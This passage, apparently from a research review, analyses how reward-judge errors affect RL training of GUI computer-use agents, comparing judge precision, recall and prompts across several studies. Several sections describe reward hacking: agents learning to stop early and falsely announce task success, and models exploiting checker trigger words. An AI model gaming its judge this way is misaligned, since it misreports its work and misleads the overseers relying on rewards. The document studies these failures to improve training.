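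Yang and colleagues leave out tasks on which the judge gives every run the same verdict. Even a low false positive rate often keeps in a task that the agent never solves. If errors are independent, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% has a 47% probability of accepting at least one of the 64 runs. At a rate of 5%, the probability is 96%.

Smaller groups reduce the problem. With four runs per task, as Li and colleagues use for *OS-Themis*, the probability of at least one false acceptance is 4% when F is 1% and 19% when F is 5%. If only one run is accepted, its advantage is +1.73.

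The reverse happens on tasks the agent has mastered. If the agent always succeeds and the judge's recall is 95%, the judge has a 96% chance of rejecting at least one of the 64 successes. If it rejects exactly one, that run gets a weight of −7.94, and the update discourages everything the agent did in it. On tasks the agent nearly always solves, false negatives get large weights and a rare false positive gets a small one.

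In their model, Rad and colleagues derive a gap of (R − F) / σ between the expected advantage of a success and that of a failure, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. The table applies this formula to the strict and lenient judges from the earlier comparison.

| Agent's success rate | Perfect judge | Strict judge (R = 80%, F = 0%) | Lenient judge (R = 100%, F = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
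| 10% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

When the agent usually fails, false positives weaken the signal much more than false negatives do. At a 50% success rate the two judges are equally good, and above that the lenient judge is better. Rad and colleagues also find that false negatives especially slow the last stage of training. The agent's remaining failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the judge accepts every success, but only in inverse proportion to training time if the judge rejects any fixed share of successes.

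The usual claim that false positives do more damage than false negatives therefore applies to agents that fail most of the time. Both of Yang and colleagues' agents failed that often at the start of training. The claim may not hold for a strong agent practising tasks it can mostly do.

A false positive on an impossible task can harm the agent's performance on other tasks, because the agent uses the same network for all of them. If the accepted run ended with a premature claim of success, the agent may start making such claims on tasks that it could have finished. On the impossible task itself, the false positive only moves probability from some failures to another, so the success rate stays at zero. If the errors are random, these shifts also cancel out over many groups. A false negative on a mastered task mostly moves probability between successes, but it can also make the agent avoid a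 method that it needs elsewhere.

Long runs have more influence than short ones in Yang and colleagues' setup, because every action gets its run's advantage and the algorithm averages over all actions in the group. If the judge accepts one failed run of 15 steps and rejects 63 runs of five steps each, the positive advantages across all actions add up to about 119 and the negative ones to about −40. Judges also tend to accept failed runs more often when the runs are long, which could compound the effect.

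The large weights come from dividing by the standard deviation, which is a design choice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division. One accepted run out of 64 then has an advantage of about +0.98, roughly twice that of an accepted run in an evenly split group. With the division, the two advantages are about +7.94 and +1, so the ratio is about eight. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, so an advantage of +7.94 doesn't produce eight times the change that +1 does.

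Two experiments with language models fit the idea that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* includes training runs on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that at R − F = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With correct rewards it scored 20.8. The formula predicts this result when the model fails most of the problems, as it did here.

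*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 48.4 over six benchmarks after GRPO training with correct rewards.

| Artificial error rate | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 47.8 | 46.8 |

A 10% false positive rate lowered the score by 1.6 points, and a 10% false negative rate lowered it by 0.6. With the paper's own training method, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.8 and 0.7 points. Each score is an average of three training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The formula predicts roughly equal losses when the model solves about half of the problems, as it did on the benchmarks, so the gap needs another explanation. The training problems may have been harder than the benchmarks, or the formula may leave out something that makes false positives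 more harmful.

Gupta and Joshi note that the literature gives conflicting advice. One study in their survey recommends prioritising precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising R − F and warn against judging a checker by precision alone. The table of advantage gaps suggests that the choice should depend on the agent's success rate, at least while errors are random.

### Errors that depend on the run

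A vision-language model judge accepts some kinds of failure more often than others. In the *OSReward* test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 11% of all failures but 30% of the deceptive ones in the hard set. These uneven errors bias the expected training update, so it no longer points in the right direction. Cai and colleagues show that the bias depends on how strongly the verdicts correlate with features of the run other than its correctness.

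Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs, fails in a way that looks like success in another 20%, and fails obviously in the remaining 60%. The judge accepts 80% of the successes, 90% of the failures that look like successes, and none of the obvious failures. Its false positive rate is 22.5% and its R − F is 0.575, so it looks usable. Suppose also that in each round, as in the imitation example, the agent learns to produce each kind of run in proportion to its share of the accepted runs. Advantage-based updates would change the agent more gradually.

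| Round | Agent's success rate | Judge's false positive rate | Runs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22.5% | 34% |
| 1 | 47% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 36% | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 24% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 9% | 90% | 89% |

At first the agent improves because the obvious failures disappear. After that, each round multiplies the odds of a real success by 8/9, and the agent slowly converges on failures that look like completed tasks. If the judge's error rates stayed at their initial values, the agent's success rate would be 76% after two rounds and 92% after three. The judge does not change, but its false positive rate rises to 90% because the agent stops producing the failures that the judge can recognise. The judge's acceptance rate keeps rising slightly, so a developer who watched only the rewards would see steady progress.

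In this example, the judge accepts one kind of failure more often than it accepts real successes. In practice, a less extreme bias could be enough to do damage, since an agent can choose how it works but can't guarantee success. For example, it can check each step, or it can stop early and announce success.

Suppose careful work succeeds 10% of the time. A judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates on the full set would accept about 19% of careful runs, including false positives. If stopping early produces runs like the failures in the hard set, the judge would accept about 30% of those. Training would then favour stopping early, even though the judge accepts 91% of real successes. Careful work would be accepted more often only if it succeeded more than about 24% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the danger, because an agent may not reliably produce runs as deceptive as those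 in the hard set. Still, training could teach an agent that sometimes stops early to do so more often, even if the agent has no intention of exploiting the judge.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests run-dependent errors under controlled conditions. In some of its arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when the word was "python", the model ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the checker accepted these wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to use the error, presumably because ordinary attempts earned more reward.

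According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the effect of rewarding a failure depends mainly on how often the failure occurs before training and how well it aligns with the true reward. A failure that the agent rarely produces has little chance to grow. GUI agents already often stop short of the goal, which is the failure that judges most often accept, so it seems common enough to grow. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers that were somewhat too high or somewhat too low, but not both. Training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to nearly 100%. The paper concludes that average error rates measured at the start of training can't predict the outcome.

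There is less evidence of this drift with realistic judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose false positive rate was 32% on answers from a weak language model and 83% on answers from a strong one, but that comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning. In a training study that scored medical answers against lists of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

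Results from Cai and colleagues also suggest that random errors aren't the whole problem. They trained four small language models on mathematics with rewards from a language model judge. Three improved, but Llama-3.2-3B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, while rewards from a rule-based checker raised it from 12.6% to 15.9%. If a judge's errors are random and its recall (R) is higher than its false positive rate (F), its rewards should improve every model, even if slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from the same work of 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a language model judge, which would put R − F at about 0.5.

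Not every run-dependent false positive leads to collapse. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These false acceptances raised the model's training reward by 8.37 points but left its accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. They didn't become more common over 800 training steps, probably because the gaps in the tests were hard for the model to find and reproduce. It isn't clear whether a GUI judge's weaknesses are more like those gaps or the word "python". Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, and most of the studies they reviewed concern mathematics.

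### Correct steps in failed runs

One objection to the claim is that a failed run can contain mostly correct steps. For example, the agent that never saved the two e-mails for backup had still selected them and opened the "Save As" dialog. If the judge accepts this run, the update strengthens the steps that found the folder, selected the e-mails and opened the dialog, along with the decision to stop there, which was the only mistake.

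The net effect of a false reward depends on the other runs in the group. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the update acts on the differences between runs, and on balance it neither encourages nor discourages a step that every run takes in the same situation. If the other 63 runs never found the folder, the accepted run stands out because it got further, and the false reward moves the agent towards the goal. The reward then works like partial credit, whereas a judge that rejected all 64 runs would have provided no signal. If the other runs also opened the dialog and then tried to save the files, the accepted run stands out because it stopped, and the agent learns to stop.

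A lenient judge might therefore help on tasks that are too hard for the agent, provided that it accepts the runs that came closest, and the judges' errors on near-complete runs make this possible. But these errors also reward the agent for stopping as soon as the judge would accept the run, and more runs reach that point as the agent improves. False positives that help early in training could do harm later, even though the formulas for random errors suggest that they matter less as the success rate rises.

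### What false negatives teach

The other objection is that false negatives do more than reduce the number of rewards. On a hard task, a single recognised success in 64 attempts gets an advantage of +7.94. If the judge misses that success, the group provides no update, so it loses as much correct signal as a false positive would add in wrong signal.

False negatives may also be most common where successes are rare. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the verifier that did worse with stronger models also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A GUI judge with 51% recall on the agent's hardest tasks would fail to reward about half of the agent's rare successes on them.

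Run-dependent false negatives can also push the agent away from correct but unusual methods, such as changing Chrome's language with shell commands. Suppose an agent solves that task in all 64 runs, 60 times through the menus and four times with shell commands, and the judge rejects only the four shell-command runs. Each rejected run gets an advantage of −3.87, and each accepted run gets +0.26. The agent learns to avoid shell commands, which may be the only practical method on another task. An imitation method would leave out the four rejected runs, which would do less harm.

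False negatives can teach a model new behaviour, just as false positives can. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model trained on it learned to answer in Chinese.

*TinyV* (2025) contains a theorem that false negatives reduce "step-wise learnability" under GRPO, compared with correct rewards. The proof measures this by how far one update moves the model. The theorem supports the view that false negatives slow learning but doesn't compare them with false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that in *TinyV*'s experiments, correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46, so the harm from false negatives lasted to the end of training.

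An experiment by Cai and colleagues poses the most serious challenge to the view that false negatives only slow learning. They trained a small mathematics model on rewards with a false positive rate of 20%. The false negative rate was 5% for answers in low-risk formats and 45% for answers in high-risk ones, such as a result outside the expected box. Recall minus the false positive rate (R − F) was therefore positive in both cases, at 0.75 and 0.35, but the model's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. Because the experiment mixed both kinds of error, the false negatives may not be the main cause. It still shows that a model can get worse under a judge that accepts successes far more often than failures.

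## What happened to agents trained on judges of different precision?

Four teams have each trained copies of a GUI agent on different judges and compared how often each copy succeeded afterwards. This is the most direct way to check whether false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The copy trained on the more precise judge usually did better, but none of the teams changed precision alone, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

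### The ZeroGUI agents

Yang and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons, in May 2025. They trained two agents, UI-TARS-7B-DPO and Aguvis-7B, each with about seven billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the training tasks from examples, and the team randomly selected 725 of the desktop tasks, about twice as many as OSWorld contains. They also selected 175 Android tasks.

The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received every screenshot of a run but none of the agent's text, because an agent may report success after failing. The judge gave four verdicts on each run, and the run earned a reward only if all four were "success".

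The agents trained first on the generated tasks and then on the benchmark's own test tasks, and the judge supplied the rewards in both stages. The benchmark's scripted checkers scored only the final agents. The table shows success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated evaluations.

| Agent and test | Before training | After generated tasks | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
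| UI-TARS, OSWorld | 17.7 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 1.3 | 20.2 ± 1.0 |
| UI-TARS, OSWorld, feasible tasks only | 11.3 ± 0.6 | 14.7 ± 1.0 | 15.8 ± 0.5 |
| Aguvis, OSWorld | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 4.9 ± 0.4 |
| Aguvis, OSWorld, feasible tasks only | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 3.6 ± 0.4 | 4.5 ± 0.4 |
| UI-TARS, AndroidLab | 45.7 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 2.1 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |

The gains on feasible desktop tasks are several times larger than the spread between evaluations, but the 1.8-point gain on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, is no larger than the spread. The last column also includes the benefit of practising the test tasks, so the middle column is a better guide to how the agents would do on new tasks.

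OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design, for which the right response is to declare failure. We calculate from the two UI-TARS rows that the agent handled about 27 of these correctly before training, 17 after the first stage and 21 after the second. Training therefore led it to solve about 15 more feasible tasks and miss about six more impossible ones.

The team suggests two causes. The judge may know too little about particular programs to tell when a task is impossible, and false positives may make the agent overconfident. A third possible cause doesn't involve the judge's errors. If most training tasks are feasible, an agent that declares failure rarely earns a reward, so training with even a perfect judge would discourage it from doing so. In a smaller experiment, the agent succeeded on 22.1% of the impossible test tasks when the team left impossible tasks out of the training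 set, compared with 41.3% when training included some. This result fits the third explanation at least as well as the other two.

### One agent, four versions of the judge

The evidence about precision comes from another small experiment. The team hand-labeled a random sample of UI-TARS's runs on generated tasks and used it to measure the precision and recall of four versions of the judge. It then trained a separate agent with each version and tested the agents on OSWorld's "Daily" tasks, which involve Chrome, Thunderbird and the VLC media player.

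| What the judge received | Precision | Recall | False positives per 100 real successes | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot, one query | 47.5% | 40.4% | 45 | low |
| All screenshots, one query | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text, one query | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four queries, unanimity rule | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

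The fourth column is calculated from precision and recall. With the agent's text, for example, the judge accepts 74.5 of every 100 successes. These make up 44.3% of everything it accepts, so it also accepts about 94 failures.

Yang and colleagues report that the agent trained on last screenshots only had a low success rate. Among the other three agents, success rates rose with the judge's precision and fell with its recall. The judge that was given the agent's text recognised the most successes, but the agent trained with it was the weakest of the three. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives do.

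The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* says the voting "drastically" reduces false positives. In this test, it reduced them by about 40%, and more than a third of the runs the voting judge accepted were still failures.

Removing the agent's text made Yang and colleagues' judge more accurate, but it made the judges in the *OSReward* test less accurate. This is probably because the *OSReward* judges saw only the last five screenshots and needed the text to know what had happened earlier. Yang and colleagues' judge saw every screenshot, so the text added little except the agent's own opinion of its work.

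### Checking the result against the noise model

In the noise model, where errors are random, the expected update is proportional to R − F. To calculate F for the four versions, we need the share of the labeled runs that really succeeded, which the paper doesn't give. UI-TARS succeeded on 17.7% of OSWorld's tasks, so 20% is a reasonable guess. The table also shows the expected gap in advantage between successes and failures after the group comparison, which is R − F divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts.

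| Version of the judge | F | R − F | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 11% | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| All screenshots | 13% | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 23% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| All screenshots, unanimity rule | 8% | 0.43 | 1.16 |

Going by R − F alone, the judge that read the agent's text should have trained the best agent, unless more than about 27% of the labeled runs were successes, in which case the voting judge has the higher R − F. The predicted order matches the actual order of the three trained agents only if more than 33% of the labeled runs were successes.

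Li and colleagues derive that if a stricter judge lowers recall (R) by δ and the false positive rate (F) by Δ, its precision rises whenever R × Δ is greater than F × δ, but R − F rises only if Δ is greater than δ. At a 20% success rate, voting lowered recall by 10.6 points and the false positive rate by 5.3 points. Precision therefore rose and R − F fell, and the agent still improved.

The advantage gap is the better predictor, ranking the four versions in the same order as the agents' results, with the last-screenshot judge far behind. This order holds at any success rate above about 18%, up to the point where the judge that read the text is no better than chance. Between 10% and 18%, the single query narrowly beats voting, and the judge that read the text is still the worst of the three that saw every screenshot. Yang and colleagues trained with the group comparison, so the advantage gap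 is the more relevant prediction, and we don't need a special theory of false positives to explain the ranking.

The predicted differences are tiny, though. A signal about 7% weaker seems too small to explain why an agent ends up 3.2 points worse. The agent's text may mislead the judge in a consistent direction. The judge would then accept failed runs in which the agent announces success, and the agent could learn to announce success whether or not it succeeded. The gap could also be due to chance.

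### How much weight the experiment can bear

There are only 78 Daily tasks, so the 1.6-point difference between the agent trained with the voting judge and the one trained with the single-query judge is a little more than one task. The difference between the best and worst of the three agents is about two and a half tasks.

The paper gives no spread for these scores, but we can estimate it from the full benchmark, where repeated evaluations differ by about one point. On a set of tasks about a fifth as large, the spread should be roughly 2.2 points. If each score is an average of four evaluations, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Voting's advantage over a single query is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Its advantage over the judge that read the text is about two standard errors. Neither estimate includes variation between training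 runs, and a second run with the same judge might well end a point or two higher or lower.

The precision and recall figures also come from a small sample. The smallest number of successful runs in the labeled set that fits all eight figures is 47. If the set had 47, the single query accepted 29 successes and 25 failures, while voting accepted 24 successes and 15 failures, so switching to voting changed the verdicts on about 15 labeled runs.

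Each change to the judge affected both precision and recall. Showing it every screenshot raised both, while adding the agent's text or using voting raised one and lowered the other. The experiment doesn't include a judge with the same recall and lower precision, or the reverse. It supports choosing the voting judge over the other three in this setup, but it can't show how many false negatives are worth accepting to avoid one false positive.

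Other choices mattered at least as much as the judge. The agent's success rate on the Daily tasks fell from 27.2% to 22.3% when GPT-4o wrote the training tasks without examples, and to 24.1% when it wrote them one at a time.

The learning method made a similar difference. An agent that imitated only accepted runs, all collected before training, reached 22.4%. Collecting new runs as the agent improved raised this to 24.5%. The team's full method, which also learns from rejected runs, reached 27.2%.

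This result seems to conflict with the team's explanation for why false positives matter more, which is that positive rewards guide the agent better than negative ones. If rejected runs contribute 2.7 points, they are informative, and errors among them should matter too. Both claims can be true if each negative reward is useful but weak, as it is under the group comparison when the judge rejects most runs.

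### Phone agents trained on four judges

Li and colleagues trained two stronger agents, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which already solved 45.3% and 47.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. For each agent, they ran the same training with each of four judges on 96 generated tasks.

One of the judges was the team's own, OS-Themis, in which one model plays several roles. The first role selects the milestones that matter for the task, such as reaching the camera preview, and the second checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after it. A reviewer then looks for failures that the checks missed and can send the milestones back for revision, and a final role gives the verdict. The team tried this judge with an 8B model and a 235B model.

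The third judge used the same 235B model but received only the last two screenshots. Li and colleagues label it "ZeroGUI", but the judge in Yang and colleagues' ZeroGUI received every screenshot and used voting, so this comparison is weak evidence about their design. The fourth, from the *SEAgent* project, is a small model trained for judging.

The judges' precision and recall below come from the team's test set of 1,409 runs, with the benchmarks' own scripted checks as labels.

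| Judge | Precision | Recall | Qwen3-VL-4B after training | Qwen3-VL-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 89.7% | 26.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| Last two screenshots (235B) | 85.5% | 70.9% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis (8B) | 86.3% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis (235B) | 92.8% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Agents trained with the small OS-Themis judge did better, by 4.8 and 1.7 points, than those trained with the judge that saw two screenshots, although the two judges have almost the same precision and recall over the whole test set. The difference may be explained by the judges' accuracy on the Android runs, which resemble the training tasks most closely. On those runs, the small OS-Themis judge had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 78.6%, while the two-screenshot judge had 79.3% and 89.8%. OS-Themis accepted about 6 failures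 for every 100 real successes, and the two-screenshot judge accepted about 23. OS-Themis had lower recall, but its precision and its R − F (0.72 against 0.64) were both higher, so either measure predicts the result.

On the Android runs, the SEAgent judge accepted only 18 of 98 successes and 3 of 90 failures, so its R − F was 0.15. That is less than a quarter of the two-screenshot judge's 0.64, and the advantage gap would also be much smaller.

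If errors were random and the agent succeeded on about 47% of its training runs, the SEAgent judge would reject all four runs on about 64% of the tasks, and the agent would learn nothing about success from those tasks. The two-screenshot judge would give four identical verdicts on only about 14% of tasks. Both formulas therefore predict much slower learning with the SEAgent judge. But each judge improved its agents by about 2.5 points on average. The smaller agent improved 1.7 points more with the SEAgent judge, and the larger agent improved 1.7 points more with the two-screenshot judge.

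This is probably the best evidence from GUI agents that a judge can miss most successes and still be useful if it rarely rewards failures, but it is weak. A gap of 1.7 points is about two of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and Li and colleagues report one score per combination, with no measure of spread. They also penalised badly formatted output, separately from the judge's reward. This penalty could have improved the agents even where the judge contributed nothing, which would make the judges look more alike than they are.

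The largest improvement in a judge brought only a small improvement in the agents. Replacing the 8B model in OS-Themis with the 235B model raised precision by 6.5 points and recall by 12.9, but the trained agents gained only 0.4 and 1.3 points. The smaller agent gained more in a separate run with the large judge, where Li and colleagues trained it on 1,024 tasks instead of 96 and it reached 55.6%. They also added a mild penalty for moving away from the original model, so the extra tasks may not account for the whole difference.

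They also tested the judges as filters for imitation. They collected 15,110 runs on Android, had each judge select the runs to keep, and trained the agents to imitate those runs. Training on the runs that OS-Themis selected raised the two agents' success rates by 6.9 and 5.0 points, clearly more than training on the runs that two simpler judges selected. Training on all 15,110 runs made the agents worse.

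Imitating every run is the same as using a judge that accepts every run, with perfect recall and a precision equal to the agent's success rate. In the simplest model of imitation, this should leave the agent unchanged, because it copies its own average behaviour. The decline could mean that the exploratory tasks were harder than the benchmark's, or that imitating a mixture of good and bad runs damages the agent's existing skills.

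### A judge whose verdicts carried almost no information

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. Its judge is the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on about 860 Chrome runs that GPT-4o had evaluated. This appears to be the judge that rejected most of the successes in the Youtu-Agent Team's test.

Their training method uses the judge differently from the others. The judge reads a whole run and marks each step as correct or incorrect. The agent then faces the same situation as in a step marked correct and earns a reward for choosing a similar action, such as clicking near the same point. A false positive therefore trains the agent to copy a wrong action.

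The team trained UI-TARS on VS Code, a code editor, with two judges: its own and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B without fine-tuning. Before training, the agent solved 13.0% of the VS Code tasks in OSWorld.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | Fine-tuned 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating accepted steps | 10.1% | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on accepted steps | 11.6% | 34.8% |

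All of these rates are multiples of 1/69, which fits three attempts at each of OSWorld's 23 VS Code tasks. The agent trained with GRPO on the fine-tuned judge's rewards succeeded in 24 of 69 attempts, and the other judge's agent succeeded in 8. This gap is too large to be chance variation in the evaluation, although it comes from one application.

Differences in precision seem to explain only part of the result. On OSWorld's professional and office software, which includes VS Code, the fine-tuned judge had a precision of 69.3%, compared with 25.6% for the 72B model when it saw every screenshot. The team also reports that the 72B model's negative predictive value was 76.6%, so 23.4% of the runs it rejected were successes, almost the same share as among the runs it accepted. Showing it only the last screenshot helped a little, as 31.7% of accepted runs and 21.3% of rejected runs were then successes.

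An R − F close to zero is enough to explain the failure to improve, without attributing it to false positives in particular. The experiment compares a useful judge with an almost useless one, so choosing by precision or by R − F would give the same judge.

The 72B model did better in the Youtu-Agent Team's test, where its precision was 70.0%. That test had shorter runs and a larger share of successes. Sun, Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's training included too few long sequences of high-resolution screenshots, and that long runs push it towards the limit of how much it can read.

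When the team also penalised the steps its judge had marked incorrect, the VS Code success rate rose from 34.8% to 37.7% with GRPO and from 23.2% to 30.4% with imitation. As in ZeroGUI, the agent learned from rejected behaviour.

The learning algorithm also mattered. Two earlier methods, DigiRL and WebRL, used the same fine-tuned judge but only its verdict on the whole run. Agents specialised in five applications averaged 11.3% before training, 21.8% after training with either of these methods, and 32.2% with the step-by-step method.

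### Stricter judging on real phones

The phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* was trained on hundreds of real phones and Android emulators, in groups of eight runs per task. Its developers at vivo AI Lab first used a judge that decided in one pass whether the task was complete, and exceptions let a run pass if it met any one of several conditions. They replaced this with a list of specific conditions that all had to hold, tied each condition to a particular screenshot, and judged every run five times. The agent's success rate on their benchmark rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

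The developers conclude that they measured the same objective more accurately. That may be partly true, since the repeated passes reduce random variation. But requiring every condition instead of any one condition also makes the judge stricter, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the reduced variation. The developers report no precision or recall with these scores, so we can only guess that most of the improvement came from fewer false positives.

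The benchmark has 150 tasks, so the gain is about seven tasks. Several fine-tuned vision-language models score each run, which counts as a success only if they all agree, and human experts decide when the models disagree. If these models apply criteria similar to those of the new training judge, part of the gain could come from the agent learning what such judges accept. A test with scripted checkers would be more convincing.

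### Rewards with deliberate errors

The judges in all these comparisons differ in many ways at once. A cleaner approach is to deliberately add errors to correct rewards. The two language model experiments described earlier did this, and in both, false positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives.

For GUI agents, the nearest equivalent is a test of entirely random rewards in *GUI-G²* (2025). It covers grounding, which means finding the element on a screenshot that an instruction describes, so it involves single answers instead of whole runs. One version used a random number as the reward, and the other used 0 or 1 at random. The second version corresponds to a judge with 50% recall and a 50% false positive rate.

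Performance declined steadily with both. The noise model predicts that such an agent will drift without improving, and most random changes to an already competent model probably make it worse. The two agents trained on the almost uninformative judge in *SEAgent* also ended below their starting point, but by no more than two or three attempts out of 69.

Sumyk and Kosovan come closer to a controlled test with complete runs, but they compare a judge's raw verdicts with corrected ones, so they vary how errors are handled rather than the errors themselves. The missing comparison is feasible because AndroidWorld and OSWorld both have scripted checkers. A team could train one agent on the scripts' verdicts, another with a fixed share of failures relabeled as successes, and a third with the same share of successes relabeled as failures. Random relabeling would leave out the errors that an agent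 can learn to exploit. Including them would require relabeling particular kinds of failure, such as runs that stop one step short of the goal.

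## What does a stricter prompt or threshold gain, and what does it cost?

A team can make a judge stricter without replacing or retraining it by writing a more demanding prompt, or by asking for a numeric score and accepting only runs above a cut-off. It can also apply the cut-off to the probability that the model assigns to the word "success" in its verdict. These changes are meant to lower the false positive rate F, but they usually lower recall R too, because some real successes are also borderline cases.

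Suppose a judge gives every run a score between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0 it accepts every run, so R (the share of successful runs it accepts) and F (the share of failed runs it accepts) are both 100%. As the cut-off rises, R and F fall together until the judge accepts nothing. Plotting R against F for every cut-off gives a curve, and the cut-off only picks a point on it. Improving the curve requires a better judge or better evidence.

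Raising the threshold rejects the lowest-scoring accepted runs. Precision rises if those runs contain a smaller share of successes than the accepted runs as a whole. If the judge scores a failure as highly as a real success, a higher threshold can't reject the failure without also rejecting the success.

### A more demanding prompt

The Youtu-Agent Team tested its six judges with two prompts on the same 272 runs. The *ZeroGUI* prompt tells the judge to describe each screenshot, consider the run as a whole and return a verdict. The *SEAgent* prompt also tells it to look for redundant steps, find the first mistake and suggest what the agent should have done. The table's last two columns show the precision that the error rates imply for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs.

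| Judge | R, ZeroGUI prompt | R, SEAgent prompt | F, ZeroGUI prompt | F, SEAgent prompt | Precision at p = 10%, ZeroGUI prompt | Precision at p = 10%, SEAgent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.8% | 50.4% | 50.8% | 30.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.6% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 18.0% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.5% | 74.1% | 33.8% | 21.1% | 20% | 28% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 71.9% | 76.8% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 19% | 19% |
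| GUI-Owl-32B | 78.4% | 71.2% | 36.8% | 24.8% | 19% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5V | 92.8% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 16.5% | 26% | 34% |

On the test set, the SEAgent prompt raised GLM-4.5V's precision from 76.8% to 82.9% and cut its recall from 92.8% to 77.0%. It removed about 17 false positives but also rejected about 22 successes that the judge had previously accepted. The change is more useful when most runs fail. With an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, it would remove about 115 false positives per 1,000 runs and reject about 16 more successes. Precision would still be only 34%, so about two-thirds of the rewards would go to failures.

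I roughly estimated the effect of each prompt with the earlier noise model. The SEAgent prompt gives a larger expected gap in advantage between successes and failures when the agent succeeds in less than about 30% of its runs. Above that rate, the ZeroGUI prompt gives a larger gap.

The Youtu-Agent Team concludes that prompts mainly trade precision against negative predictive value, with little overall improvement. That describes GLM-4.5V well, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted far fewer failures with the SEAgent prompt and lost almost no recall, so the prompt evidently helped it distinguish successful runs from failed ones. GUI-Owl-7B became slightly more lenient. A prompt that makes one model stricter may therefore do little or nothing for another.

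The trade-off also varied by application. On Chrome tasks, by our reconstruction from the published rates, the stricter prompt cut GLM-4.5V's false positives from six to three, and the model still accepted all 16 successes. On tasks in the image editor GIMP, the stricter prompt removed one false positive but lost three of 15 successes, so precision stayed at 75%. These samples are small, but they suggest that an average over applications can hide those where a stricter prompt doesn't improve precision.

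Another kind of strict prompt lists the conditions that a run must meet. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a judge that receives success conditions derived for each instruction and a selected part of the run. An explicit list should help with runs that stop short of the goal, since the judge has to check each condition. Sun and colleagues suggest prompting the judge to verify completion explicitly, but they haven't tested it.

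Long lists of conditions also lower recall. If a run must pass every condition and the judge correctly confirms each one 97% of the time, recall is about 86% with five conditions and 74% with ten, assuming that the errors are independent. BlueLM-GUI's training judge required every condition to hold, so it may have lost some recall this way.

### A cut-off on a score

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that uses both the graphical interface and typed commands, keeping only runs that its judge, GPT-5.4, scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge receives the instruction, a condensed log of the agent's actions and command results, and up to 15 screenshots in order, and returns a short explanation with each score.

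The judge's prompt defines a score of 1.0 as fully completed and 0.7 to 0.9 as mostly completed with minor issues. The cut-off is inside the second range, so a judge following the prompt could pass a flawed run. To check how often this happened, three annotators labeled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs from each of 16 applications without seeing the scores.

| Human label | Accepted runs (480) | Rejected runs (480) |
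|---|---|---|
| Full success | 475 | 25 |
| Partial success | 5 | 406 |
| Failure | 0 | 49 |

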